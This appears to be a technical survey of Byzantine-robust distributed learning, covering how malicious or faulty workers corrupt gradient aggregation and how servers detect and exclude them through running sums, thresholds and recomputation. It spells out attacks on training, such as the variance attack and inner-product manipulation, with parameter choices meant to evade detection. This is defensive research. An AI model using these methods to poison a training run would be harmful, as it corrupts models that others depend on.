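# Identifying and excluding malicious workers in distributed learning

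## How distributed training works and how workers can corrupt it

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer calculates from its own sample of the data how the model should change, and the system combines the results into one update. This lets people train models that need more computation than a single computer can supply. But a computer that sends wrong results, because it is broken or because someone wants to do harm, can spoil the model. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in Byzantine-robust learning have looked for training procedures that work despite such computers. Many of their methods only limit the damage. Others try to identify the computers responsible and exclude them for the rest of the run, though researchers disagree about whether that is worth doing.

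### The training loop

A model such as a neural network is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so each step estimates it from a small random batch of examples. This estimate, called a stochastic gradient, is noisy but right on average.

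In the data-parallel version of this procedure a server holds the model and n workers compute the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe it as a series of synchronous rounds. The server sends the current parameters x to every worker. Worker i draws a batch, computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ and sends it back. The server then averages what it has received and takes a step:

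new x = x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The extra machines are useful because averaging their gradients reduces the error. If the errors of the n gradients are independent and each has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) note in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that no other rule does better when every worker is honest.

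A single false value can corrupt the mean. If three workers training a model with one parameter send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 1.0. If the third worker instead sends −100, the mean falls to −32.7, and the server takes a step more than thirty times too long in the wrong direction. The median falls only to 0.9.

A worker that knows what the others have sent can also set the mean to any value it chooses. To make the mean −5 in this example, the third worker sends 3 × (−5) − (0.9 + 1.0) = −16.9. More generally, Blanchard and colleagues prove that if a weighted average gives every worker some weight, a single worker can force it to produce any output, in any number of dimensions.

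### Byzantine workers

Wrong gradients often come from machines that nobody has attacked. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable connections as causes. The hardest to notice is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and raises no error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports that such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training, and that Gemini's developers reported them every week or two. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the bad value can pass through the gradients into the model while the loss looks normal, and the errors that look largest at first are not always the ones that do lasting damage.

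Malicious workers matter most when the trainer does not own the machines. In federated learning, the workers are people's phones and other devices, which hold their owners' data. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that an outsider can reprogram and take over these devices. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet on hardware that anyone may contribute. Unlike the simple loop above, it splits the model itself between machines. An attacker who controls the connection between a worker and the server may not need to control the worker's machine.

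The standard way to cover all these cases is to treat corrupt workers as Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything. The term comes from "The Byzantine Generals Problem", a 1982 paper on distributed computing by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. Byzantine workers may know the server's algorithm and every other worker's gradient, and they may collude. Honest workers follow the procedure and send true stochastic gradients. The server is also honest. The largest fraction of workers assumed to be Byzantine is α, so with n = 10 and α = 0.4 there are at most four. A procedure that is safe against this adversary is also safe against a broken chip. The definition does not distinguish workers by how much harm they do, so a machine that is merely slow counts as Byzantine, as does a saboteur.

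Papers differ on whether the set of Byzantine workers can change during training. Chen and colleagues let it change from round to round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) keeps it fixed for the whole run. This matters for exclusion because removing a worker permanently makes sense only if its past behavior is some guide to its future behavior, which isn't guaranteed when the set can change.

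Nearly all of this work requires α to be below one half. Suppose five of ten workers send values near 1 and the other five send values near −1. Either group could be the honest one, and a server that sees only the gradients cannot tell which. An honest majority resolves this ambiguity. In one dimension, this is because the median lies in any interval that contains more than half of the values, wherever the rest are.

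Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how the problem worsens as α grows. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the spread of the honest gradients (their mean squared distance from that average), and consider the largest value this ratio can take. For any rule, this worst-case value is finite only if α < 1/2, and it is at least α/(1 − 2α). That lower bound is 0.125 at α = 0.1, 2 at α = 0.4 and 24.5 at α = 0.49, so even the best possible protection weakens well before α reaches 1/2, where protection becomes impossible.

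### Five attacks

Experiments in this field use a small set of attacks. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used all five attacks described below. They trained image classifiers with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, on datasets including CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

In label flipping, the worker runs the correct computation on falsified data. With classes numbered 0 to 9, it replaces each label ℓ with 9 − ℓ, so aeroplanes (class 0) are labelled as trucks (class 9). A software bug or a poisoned dataset could have the same effect.

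In a delayed-gradient attack, a worker sends a gradient that was correct for an earlier version of the model. Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the delay at 1,000 rounds. An honest worker that lags badly would look much the same.

In a sign-flipping attack, a malicious worker sends −g instead of the honest gradient g. If a fraction α of the workers do this and the server takes a plain mean, that mean is about (1 − 2α)g. At α = 0.4, the step still points in the right direction but is a fifth of its proper length.

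Inner-product manipulation generalises sign flipping. The workers send −εg, where g is the gradient and ε is a positive factor, and sign flipping is the case ε = 1. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced the attack, which exploits a gap in earlier guarantees. Those guarantees kept the server's output within some distance of the true gradient, but training needs the two to point broadly the same way, meaning that their inner product must be positive. Late in training the true gradient is close to zero, so a vector can be very near it and still point the opposite way. In the paper's example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest median but has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the update makes the model worse.

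The best ε for an attacker depends on the defence. Xie and colleagues found that large negative values defeat the coordinate-wise median and small ones defeat Krum (both defined below). In what they called the safeguard attack, Allen-Zhu and colleagues tuned the factor against their own algorithm. They used 0.6 to stay just under its threshold for suspicion and 0.7 to cross it occasionally.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the variance attack, which is often called by the paper's title. Honest gradients differ from one another because each is computed from a different batch. The attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each gradient entry, then all send μ shifted by z standard deviations, with z small enough that the false value sits among the honest ones. They choose z according to how many honest workers they need to form a majority.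 With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, they need two honest workers whose values lie even further from the mean in the same direction. Those 26 workers are a majority, so the false value becomes the median. Tables of the normal distribution give z = 1.75. The attackers can estimate μ and σ from the data on the machines they control, without spying on other workers.

With four Byzantine workers out of ten, Allen-Zhu and colleagues put the permitted shift at only 0.3 standard deviations, but that can be enough to move a parameter the wrong way. Suppose an entry of the gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The false value is then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which does not stand out among honest values that mostly run from −1 to 1. If four workers in ten send it, even the plain mean is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.02, which has the wrong sign.

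Attacks with the same name can differ in strength from paper to paper, so their results may not be comparable. For example, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) used a shift of one full standard deviation for the variance attack and a factor of 0.1 for inner-product manipulation.

### Rules that work one round at a time

The usual defence is to replace the mean in the training loop with a robust aggregator, a rule that limits how far a few false gradients can move the output. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median. The server takes the median of each gradient entry separately, so the resulting vector may not match any gradient a worker sent.

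The geometric median, with each gradient treated as a single point, is the point whose distances to all n gradients have the smallest sum. Because the distances are not squared, one remote gradient cannot dominate the result, as it can with the mean, which minimizes the sum of squared distances.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − αn − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and α is the fraction that are Byzantine. It keeps the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest. Counting only near neighbours is meant to defeat collusion. Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, one Byzantine worker sends −101, and another sends −16, which is then the mean of all seven values. A rule that minimised the sum of squared distances to all the other gradients would choose −16. Krum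 counts only three neighbours here, so −16 scores about 857 and 1.0 scores 0.06.

Krum's guarantee requires 2αn + 2 < n, so at most three of ten workers can be Byzantine. Krum also loses the benefit of averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that when all workers are honest, it may need up to n times as many steps as the mean. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that MultiKrum withstands Byzantine workers in the same sense as Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues later bounded how far its output can be from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest gradients.

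*Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives the server a little data of its own for testing gradients. For each gradient, the server estimates how much a step along it would reduce the loss on a small test batch, then subtracts a penalty for the gradient's size. It drops the b gradients that score worst and averages the other n − b, where b is its guess at the number of Byzantine workers and must not be too low. The server draws the batch after the gradients arrive, so no worker can tailor its gradient to the batch. Because the server checks gradients against its own data, Zeno does not need an honest majority; in theory one honest worker is enough. The test is noisy, though, because the batches are small. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta used four examples per batch, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues used ten.

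None of these rules keeps a record of how workers behaved in earlier rounds. If Krum or Zeno rejects a worker's gradient in one round, the rejection has no effect on the next round, and the variance attack exploits this. A history-based method tracks each worker across rounds, so it can count a worker's past behavior against it.

### What to do with a suspicious worker

A server that has reason to suspect a worker can remove it permanently, based either on the worker's record or on a recomputation check, in which another machine repeats the calculation. It can filter the worker out for the current round only, without carrying the suspicion into later rounds. It can limit how far any gradient can move the model, without identifying which workers are malicious. Or it can take no action, on the assumption that the worker's gradients do little harm.

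Excluding workers can go wrong in two ways. A false exclusion is the removal of an honest worker, and a missed attacker is a Byzantine worker that stays in. A stricter test catches more attackers but also removes more honest workers who happened to draw unusual batches. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, whose algorithm removes suspects permanently, chose their thresholds to avoid false exclusions. Under their assumptions, honest workers stay in with high probability, and some Byzantine workers inevitably stay too but cannot slow training by much. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk".

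Permanently excluding honest workers by mistake loses their work and raises the share of Byzantine workers among those that remain. If four of ten workers are Byzantine and two honest ones are removed, four of the remaining eight are Byzantine, so the honest majority that every majority-based rule relies on is gone. When a per-round filter makes the same mistake, the two workers return in the next round. A missed attacker can keep sending false gradients until the run ends, and the damage depends on the attack. Flipping a label and making a well-chosen shift of 0.3 standard deviations are both Byzantine behaviour, but they may not be equally harmful.

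## The case for permanent exclusion on a worker's record

A server can sometimes identify an attacker by adding up all the gradients each worker has sent, even when no single gradient looks wrong. The errors in honest gradients are random and largely cancel over many rounds. An attacker who wants to move the model in some direction has to keep pushing that way, and the pushes add up. Supporters of exclusion conclude that the server should keep a running sum for each worker and permanently remove any worker whose sum is further from the others than chance can explain.

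Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent removal too risky, but they proved that a defence needs some kind of record. Their proof covers every method whose result would stay the same if the workers' names were shuffled in each round, including the median and Krum. For any such method, given enough workers, there is a simple problem on which the expected error stays above a level proportional to ασ², however long training lasts, where σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. This supports keeping a record but doesn't show that exclusion is necessary, since a server can use a record without removing anyone.

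### How a small bias adds up

Suppose a model has one parameter, and an honest worker's gradient differs from the true gradient by a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every round. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so their sum after t rounds has standard deviation √t. A Byzantine worker instead sends the true gradient shifted by 0.3 in every round. As in the variance attack, this shift does not stand out in a single round, but after t rounds the shifts add up to 0.3t.

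Suppose the server removes any worker whose errors sum to more than 4√t after t rounds, which is four standard deviations of an honest worker's sum. The biased worker crosses this threshold when 0.3t = 4√t, so t = (4/0.3)², or about 178 rounds.

| Rounds | Typical honest sum (√t) | Threshold (4√t) | Sum with bias 0.3 | Sum with bias 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
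| 178 | 13.3 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 26.7 |
| 712 | 26.7 | 106.7 | 213.6 | 106.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

An attacker that halves its bias lasts four times as long, to about round 712. To last for a whole run of T rounds, it must keep its total bias below 4√T, so its average bias per round must stay below 4/√T. That limit is 0.4 for a run of 100 rounds, 0.04 for 10,000 and 0.004 for a million. The server may never catch such an attacker, but the longer the run, the less harm the attacker can do per round without being caught.

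The same arithmetic applies to a model with millions of parameters. If the attacker shifts every entry of the gradient by 0.3 standard deviations, the shift is about 0.3 times as long as a typical honest error. The sum of the honest errors still grows like √t, and the sum of the shifts grows like t.

The example leaves out two difficulties. First, a threshold of four standard deviations will sometimes catch an honest worker. With normally distributed errors this happens in about one check in 16,000, and the server checks every worker in every round. The proofs therefore use a larger multiplier, which grows very slowly with the number of workers and rounds. Second, a real server does not know the true gradient, so it has to compare the workers with one another.

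### ByzantineSGD

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li turned this argument into ByzantineSGD, an algorithm for convex problems, in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest everywhere.

The more obvious way to reduce noise is for each worker to average many gradients within a round, until the honest workers nearly agree and outliers stand out. Alistarh and colleagues calculated that each worker would need about 1/ε² gradients per round, for at least 1/ε rounds. Here ε is how far the final loss may be above its minimum, not the attack factor in inner-product manipulation. With ε = 0.01, that is a million gradients per worker. In ByzantineSGD, each worker computes one gradient per round, and the server averages across rounds.

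The server keeps two running sums for worker i:

Bᵢ = Σ gᵢ(s)

Aᵢ = Σ gᵢ(s) · (x(s) − x(1))

Both sums run over all rounds s so far. gᵢ(s) is the worker's gradient in round s, x(s) is the model in that round, and the dot is an inner product. Bᵢ is a vector that detects a steady push in one direction, as in the example above. Aᵢ is a single number that weights each gradient by how far the model has moved from its starting point.

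The server needs Aᵢ because an attacker can time its errors so that they cancel in Bᵢ and still do harm. Suppose a single parameter starts at 0 and later swings between 2 and 4. A Byzantine worker adds 1 to its gradient when the parameter is at 2, which pushes the parameter lower, and subtracts 1 when it is at 4, which pushes it higher. These errors cancel in Bᵢ every two rounds, but they widen the swings. In Aᵢ they contribute 1 × 2 − 1 × 4 = −2 every two rounds, and these contributions accumulate.

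For a convex loss, Aᵢ and Bᵢ together account for the harm that matters. The damage from an error depends on its inner product with x(s) − x*, where x* is the unknown best model. This vector is the sum of x(s) − x(1) and x(1) − x*. Aᵢ directly measures the harm through the first part. The second part is the same in every round, so if the errors in Bᵢ have a small sum, they cannot do much harm through it, wherever x* is.

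The server compares each worker's Aᵢ with the median of all the workers' values, and each Bᵢ with that of a centrally placed worker. It also checks whether each worker's latest gradient is too far from a central one. A worker that fails any of these three checks is excluded for the rest of the run, and training continues from the current model. Restarting without the excluded worker would waste all the earlier rounds, and Alistarh and colleagues proved that it is unnecessary, because a worker cannot do much damage before it crosses a threshold. They also proved that, with high probability, no honest worker ever fails a check.

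Leaving out constants and logarithms, ByzantineSGD reaches accuracy ε in this many rounds:

1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + α²/ε²

The first two terms give the rounds needed for ordinary training with n honest workers, and the third gives the extra rounds needed when some workers are Byzantine. With ε = 0.01, n = 100 and α = 0.1, each term equals 100, so Byzantine workers increase the number of rounds by half. Raising α to 0.4 increases the third term to 1,600, which is more than the other two combined.

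The second term shrinks as the trainer adds machines, but the third does not. Once n passes about 1/α², extra machines hardly help. That threshold is 100 machines when α = 0.1 and about six when α = 0.4. Even so, 1,800 rounds is far fewer than the roughly 10,000 that one honest machine would need alone.

The third term is unavoidable, because Alistarh and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors and applies to every algorithm, including those that never remove a worker. The proof covers α below 0.1 and uses a problem with only one parameter. The loss is a straight line between −D and D, with a slope of either ε/D or −ε/D. Its minimum is at −D if the slope is positive and at D if it is negative, so an algorithm must determine the sign of the slope to get within ε of the minimum.

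Each honest gradient is the slope plus noise with standard deviation V. Over T rounds, a worker's gradients add up to ±Tε/D, with noise of about V√T. The sums in the two cases therefore differ by 2ε√T/(VD) standard deviations. If this is much smaller than α, the honest workers' records look almost the same in both cases, and the Byzantine workers can send records that hide the remaining difference. The server therefore cannot tell which loss it is minimizing until T reaches the order of α²V²D²/ε².

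The same construction limits any identification method. If the server could identify the Byzantine workers before that point, it could discard their records and, with enough honest workers, determine the sign of the slope from the rest. The lower bound rules this out, so no analysis of their records can identify sufficiently careful attackers.

### SafeguardSGD

The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many local minima, and it also has saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who included all three designers of ByzantineSGD, presented SafeguardSGD, a version of that algorithm for non-convex problems, at ICLR 2021.

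SafeguardSGD also keeps two sums per worker, again called Aᵢ and Bᵢ, but now both are plain sums of gradients and differ only in how far back they go. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends the model to every worker still on its list, which starts with all n, and collects their gradients.
2. It divides each gradient by the number of workers on the list and adds the result to that worker's Aᵢ and Bᵢ. Bᵢ restarts from zero every T₀ rounds, and Aᵢ restarts every T₁ rounds, which is a longer window.
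3. It picks a median worker for each sum. For Bᵢ, this can be any worker whose sum is within a threshold τ₀ of the sums of more than n/2 workers, counting itself. For Aᵢ, the threshold is τ₁.
4. It strikes from the list every worker whose Bᵢ is more than 2τ₀ from the median worker's, or whose Aᵢ is more than 2τ₁ from the median worker's.
5. It averages this round's gradients, adds a little random noise and takes a step. The noise helps the model leave saddle points.

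Suppose five workers have sums of −3, 0, 2, 4 and 15, and the threshold is 5. Each of the first four has at least three sums within 5 of its own, counting itself, so any of them can be the median worker. If the server picks the one at −3, the worker at 4 is 7 away. A cutoff at the threshold would remove that worker, but a cutoff at twice the threshold keeps it. The server still removes the worker at 15, which is 18 away.

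The list stays in place when a sum restarts, so a removed worker stays out, although in a variant the server periodically readmits everyone. The restarts limit how far back the evidence goes. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) notes that ByzantineSGD uses the whole run of T rounds, while SafeguardSGD's longer window is of order T^(5/8). Ignoring constants, that is about 5,600 rounds in a run of a million.

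A shorter window lets a patient attacker apply a larger average bias. In the one-parameter example, the attacker's allowance starts afresh in each window, so a window of W rounds limits the average bias to 4/√W. That is about 0.05 for 5,600 rounds, against 0.004 for a record covering the full million. A window of fewer than 178 rounds would never catch a bias of 0.3. But a long record lets an attacker accumulate a large allowance and use it in one burst.

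The order of the steps also lets every attacker get at least one gradient into the model, because the average in step 5 still includes the workers that the server has just excluded. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this by having four of ten workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. The server excluded these workers, but their one contribution had already ruined the model beyond recovery. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume in their proof that no gradient is so extreme, and note that one more check within the round would enforce this. ByzantineSGD already applies such a check before averaging.

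### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem for SafeguardSGD concerns approximate local minima. These are points where the gradient is no longer than ε and the loss does not curve downwards sharply in any direction (every eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives is at least −√ε). Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, at least a constant fraction of the models visited are of this kind after a number of rounds of order

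(α² + 1/n) · d · (f(x₀) − min f) / ε⁴

Here f is the loss, x₀ is the starting model, and d is the number of parameters. The formula omits logarithmic factors. If the goal is only to reach a point with a small gradient, even a saddle point, the formula no longer depends on d and one window is enough.

The formula's first factor shows how much the attackers can slow training, though the formula can't predict how long real training takes, since d can be in the billions. With ten workers, all honest, the factor is 0.1. With α = 0.4 it is 0.26, so training needs up to 2.6 times as many rounds. With 100 workers, the same α raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.17, or 17 times. If α is below 1/√n (fewer than ten Byzantine workers in a hundred), the Byzantine workers at most double the number of rounds. In that range the bound matches the best one known for training without attackers under the same assumptions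 about the loss.

The theorem needs α below one half and a loss whose slope and curvature change smoothly. It also makes three assumptions about the workers.

The first assumption is that no honest gradient is ever further than some fixed distance V from the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that the result still holds, with extra logarithmic factors, if large errors are only as rare as they are under a normal distribution, and Dorfman and colleagues say much the same of their own analysis, which makes the same assumption. The objection is stronger for heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are much more common. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that such noise is widespread in deep learning. Under such noise, an honest worker that draws one very unusual batch could look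 like an attacker.

The second assumption is that all honest workers draw from the same data, so their gradients are right on average. This is plausible when one organisation gives every machine access to the whole dataset, but it fails for phones that hold their owners' photographs. If a phone's data differ steadily from everyone else's, so do its honest gradients, and the total difference grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the one-parameter example, an honest phone with an offset of 0.3 would be excluded at round 178, just like the attacker. A longer record makes it more likely that such a phone is excluded.

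Third, the Byzantine workers are the same ones throughout the run.

### Why honest workers stay in

The proof starts from a bound on sums of random vectors. If each of T random vectors has mean zero given the ones before it, and none is longer than M, then their sum is longer than M√(2T ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01, this length is about 3.3M√T. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters.

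Allen-Zhu and colleagues apply this to every honest worker in every round of a window of T rounds. They measure noise in units of V and allow a total probability of failure set by p. Let u = √(tC)/n, where t is the number of rounds since the window began and C = ln(16nT/p). We divide by n because the algorithm scales its sums. With probability at least 1 − p/4, each honest worker's sum stays within 4u of the sum of the true gradients, and the rest follows from the triangle inequality.

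Any two honest sums are at most 8u apart, which is the threshold. Honest workers are a majority, so each has enough neighbours to be the median worker, and the server can always find one. It may choose a Byzantine worker, but that worker must have more than half of all workers within 8u, and at least one of these is honest. The chosen worker's sum is therefore within 8u + 4u = 12u of the truth and within 8u + 8u = 16u of every honest worker's sum. The server removes a worker only if its sum is more than twice the threshold, or 16u, from the chosen worker's, so it never removes an honest worker.

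A Byzantine worker that is still on the list is also within 16u of the median worker, and so within 28u of the truth. There are at most αn of these workers, so together they can shift the sum of the server's averages over the window by at most about 28α√(TC), plus a small amount for the last gradient each one sends before removal. Their average effect per round is therefore at most about 28α√(C/T), which shrinks like 1/√T, as in the one-parameter example.

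A small total error is still not quite enough, because of the timing problem that Aᵢ dealt with in ByzantineSGD. Errors that cancel overall can do harm if they arrive at the right moments, and without convexity there is no single x* to measure them against. The proof handles this by using the smoothness of the loss, which means that the true gradient changes little over a short enough window (of order 1/γ rounds, where γ is the learning rate). Errors that cancel in the sum therefore nearly cancel in their effect on the loss. This is why SafeguardSGD uses windows, and it needs the longer window because moving away from a saddle point takes more rounds than going down an ordinary slope.

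Under the assumptions, a worker that the server has removed is almost certainly Byzantine, but the theorem does not guarantee that the server will catch every attacker, or even any. The lower bound for ByzantineSGD suggests that no theorem could guarantee this. In the experiments, SafeguardSGD caught none of the workers that flipped labels, and lost no accuracy by keeping them.

### Setting the threshold in practice

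The thresholds in the proof are much too high to use in practice. With ten workers, a window of 100,000 rounds and p = 0.01, removal begins at about 74√t in units of V, before the scaling by n. A worker with a bias of 0.3V would stay for about 60,000 rounds before being removed. The server would also have to know V, which it usually doesn't.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore used a different rule in their experiments, which sets the threshold from the workers' own sums. For each worker, the server lists the distances from its sum to every worker's sum, including the zero distance to itself. With ten workers it takes the sixth smallest distance as that worker's score. The worker with the lowest score becomes the median worker, and the server calls its score S. It then removes any worker whose distance from the median worker is at least

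1.5 × max{S, 5}

S grows as the honest sums drift apart, so the threshold rises too. The 5 matters at the start of each window, when all the sums are close to zero and ordinary noise could otherwise get an honest worker removed.

The appendix also gives the rule with "min" in place of "max", which must be a misprint. With "min", the threshold could never exceed 7.5. After 100 rounds of one run, honest workers' sums were already between 5.3 and 6.3 apart. With √t growth, the largest of these distances would pass 7.5 at about round 142, well within the shorter window of 500 rounds, and the rule would start excluding honest workers.

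That run was under the variance attack. S was between 5.3 and 6.3, which puts the threshold between 8.0 and 9.5. The Byzantine sums were clearly over it, at least 12.5 from the honest ones. Simple arithmetic predicts about the same relative gap. After 100 rounds, two honest sums should be √200, or 14.1, typical errors apart. A Byzantine sum with a steady shift of 0.3 and no noise of its own should be √(100 + 30²), or 31.6, from an honest one. The predicted ratio is 2.2, and the measured ratio is at least 2. The server had caught all four attackers by round 150.

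Karimireddy and colleagues complained that SafeguardSGD needed different thresholds for different attacks, which is a serious flaw when an attacker can change its method after the tuning. The published version addresses this by using the same rule and the same windows against every attack. The paper is unclear about whether the server still needs an honest worker. According to the main text, setting the thresholds requires a trial run on one, but according to the appendix, the first version used a trial of 20 passes over the data and the later version uses none. The constant 5 still depends on the task, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose it from the length of an honest gradient at the start of training. Someone training a different network would have to find their own value. They would also have no written proof for the practical rule, since Allen-Zhu and colleagues claim that a similar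 proof holds but do not give it.

The rule also requires memory and time. The server stores two sums per worker, each as large as the model. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, that is 8 gigabytes per worker. In every round, the server compares every pair of workers, which means 45 pairs for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand.

A smaller record keeps only a score for each worker. *FedTrident* (2026) does this for vehicles that jointly train a classifier of road conditions. In every round, a detector judges each vehicle's update, and the server raises or lowers the vehicle's rating accordingly. The server blacklists a vehicle once its rating falls to a floor. One false alarm is therefore unlikely to get an honest vehicle banned, and an upper limit on ratings stops an attacker from building up an arbitrarily high one. But the ratings are only as reliable as the detector,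 so a worker whose bias is too small to notice in any single round would pass every time and its rating would rise.

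## The case for recomputing a worker's gradient before banning it

A method that compares workers has to allow for noise, and a careful attacker can send false gradients that stay within that allowance. Recomputation avoids this problem because there is only one correct gradient for a given model and batch. If a second machine repeats a worker's calculation and gets a different answer, at least one is wrong, and further repeats will show which. On this view, a server should ban a worker only when other workers have proved that its gradient was wrong.

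A single recomputation check would expose the biased worker that took 178 rounds to catch with a running sum, and it would expose a bias a thousand times smaller just as easily. An honest worker with a very unusual batch would still pass, because the machine that recomputes its gradient uses the same batch. The server therefore needs no threshold and no estimate of how noisy honest gradients are.

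Recomputing a worker's gradient works as a check only under three conditions. Other machines must have the worker's data, which rules out phones that keep their owners' photographs private. They must also know which batch the worker should have used, or a dishonest worker could pick examples that suit it, compute their gradient correctly, and pass the check. The usual solution is a public random seed, a number from which every machine generates the same sequence of random choices. Finally, two honest machines must get the same result from the same calculation, which ordinary hardware does not guarantee.

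Recomputing a worker's gradient shows only whether the worker followed its instructions. It catches a worker that flips labels, because the machine repeating the computation uses the correct ones. If the shared dataset itself contains flipped labels, every honest machine will reproduce the same harmful gradient.

### Randomized reactive redundancy

The second machine may be Byzantine too, so repeating the computation once does not show which machine is at fault. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, worked out how many repeats the server needs. Let f be αn, the maximum number of Byzantine workers (f no longer stands for the loss). The server gives each data point to f + 1 workers. At least one is honest, so if all copies of the gradient match, they are correct.

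If the copies differ, at least one worker sent a wrong gradient, but the server cannot yet identify which. It then gives the same data point to f more workers. Of the resulting 2f + 1 copies, at least f + 1 come from honest workers and are identical, so the majority is right and every worker outside it is Byzantine. The server removes those workers for the rest of the run, lowers f and n to match, and updates the model with the correct gradient.

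Workers can save bandwidth by sending combinations of gradients. Suppose there are three workers, one of them Byzantine, and three data points with gradients 1, 2 and 3. Each worker computes two of the gradients and sends one number:

- Worker 1 sends g₁ + 2g₂ = 5.
- Worker 2 sends −g₂ + g₃ = 1.
- Worker 3 sends −g₁ − 2g₃ = −7.

The server can work out the total, 6, from any two of these numbers. If worker 3 sends −5 instead, the three pairs give totals of 6, 4 and 5, which reveals a fault. Each worker then computes the one gradient it had skipped and reports what the other two workers should have sent, and a majority vote identifies worker 3 as the faulty one.

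Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number computed. Checking every round gives an efficiency of 1/(f + 1), or a quarter when f = 3. That is about twice the efficiency of DRACO, an earlier scheme that always computes 2f + 1 copies, but three quarters of the work is still duplication, even if no worker is malicious.

Their solution is to check only some rounds, at random. In each round the workers send ordinary gradients, and the server then decides with probability q to check them before updating the model. An attacker cannot tell in advance which rounds are safe. The expected efficiency is at least

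1 − q · 2f/(2f + 1)

If a Byzantine worker tampers with its gradient in each round with probability p, its chance of surviving t rounds is at most (1 − qp)^t. While all f Byzantine workers are still in, the chance that a round's update includes a false gradient is

(1 − (1 − p)^f) · (1 − q)

With f = 3, q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the efficiency is at least 0.914, and each attacker has about a 1.8% chance of going undetected for 200 rounds. But until the server catches the first attacker, about 44% of updates include a false gradient.

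The figure of 0.914 understates the computation that checks require, because it averages the efficiency of individual rounds. Over ten rounds with one full check, the workers compute 9 + 7 = 16 rounds' worth of gradients and the server uses ten, or 62.5%. A check that finds nothing needs only four copies, which raises the share to 10/13, or 77%. Both shares are far higher than the 25% that results from checking every round.

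An attacker can go undetected for longer by tampering less often, but this doesn't let it send more false gradients in total. Each false gradient has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so on average nine get through before the server catches the attacker, however often it tampers.

Nine may be too many, because the server takes a plain mean in unchecked rounds and an attacker can make a false gradient as large as it likes. Gupta and Vaidya argue that faults that eventually stop do no lasting harm, because training converges from any starting point. That is reasonable for a convex loss, but a neural network may not recover, as the one-round attack on SafeguardSGD showed. A scheme that leaves most rounds unchecked therefore also needs some limit on how much each gradient can change the model.

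Gupta and Vaidya also let q change during training. The server chooses the q that minimizes

(1 − λ) · (1 − efficiency)² + λ · (chance of a false update)²

where λ = 1 − e^(−loss), so avoiding false updates matters more when the loss is high. Take f = 3 and p = 0.2 again. A ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.3, which makes λ = 0.9 and the best q about 0.74. Once the loss has fallen to 0.1, the best q is about 0.03. When the server has caught all f attackers, q drops to zero. But the server has to guess p, and an attacker that waits until the loss is low will face few checks.

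The server can also vary q between workers. Gupta and Vaidya suggest checking outliers and workers with poor reliability scores more often. This would be a safer way to use SafeguardSGD's records, because the server would check a worker with a bad record more often but ban it only if it failed a check.

### BTARD

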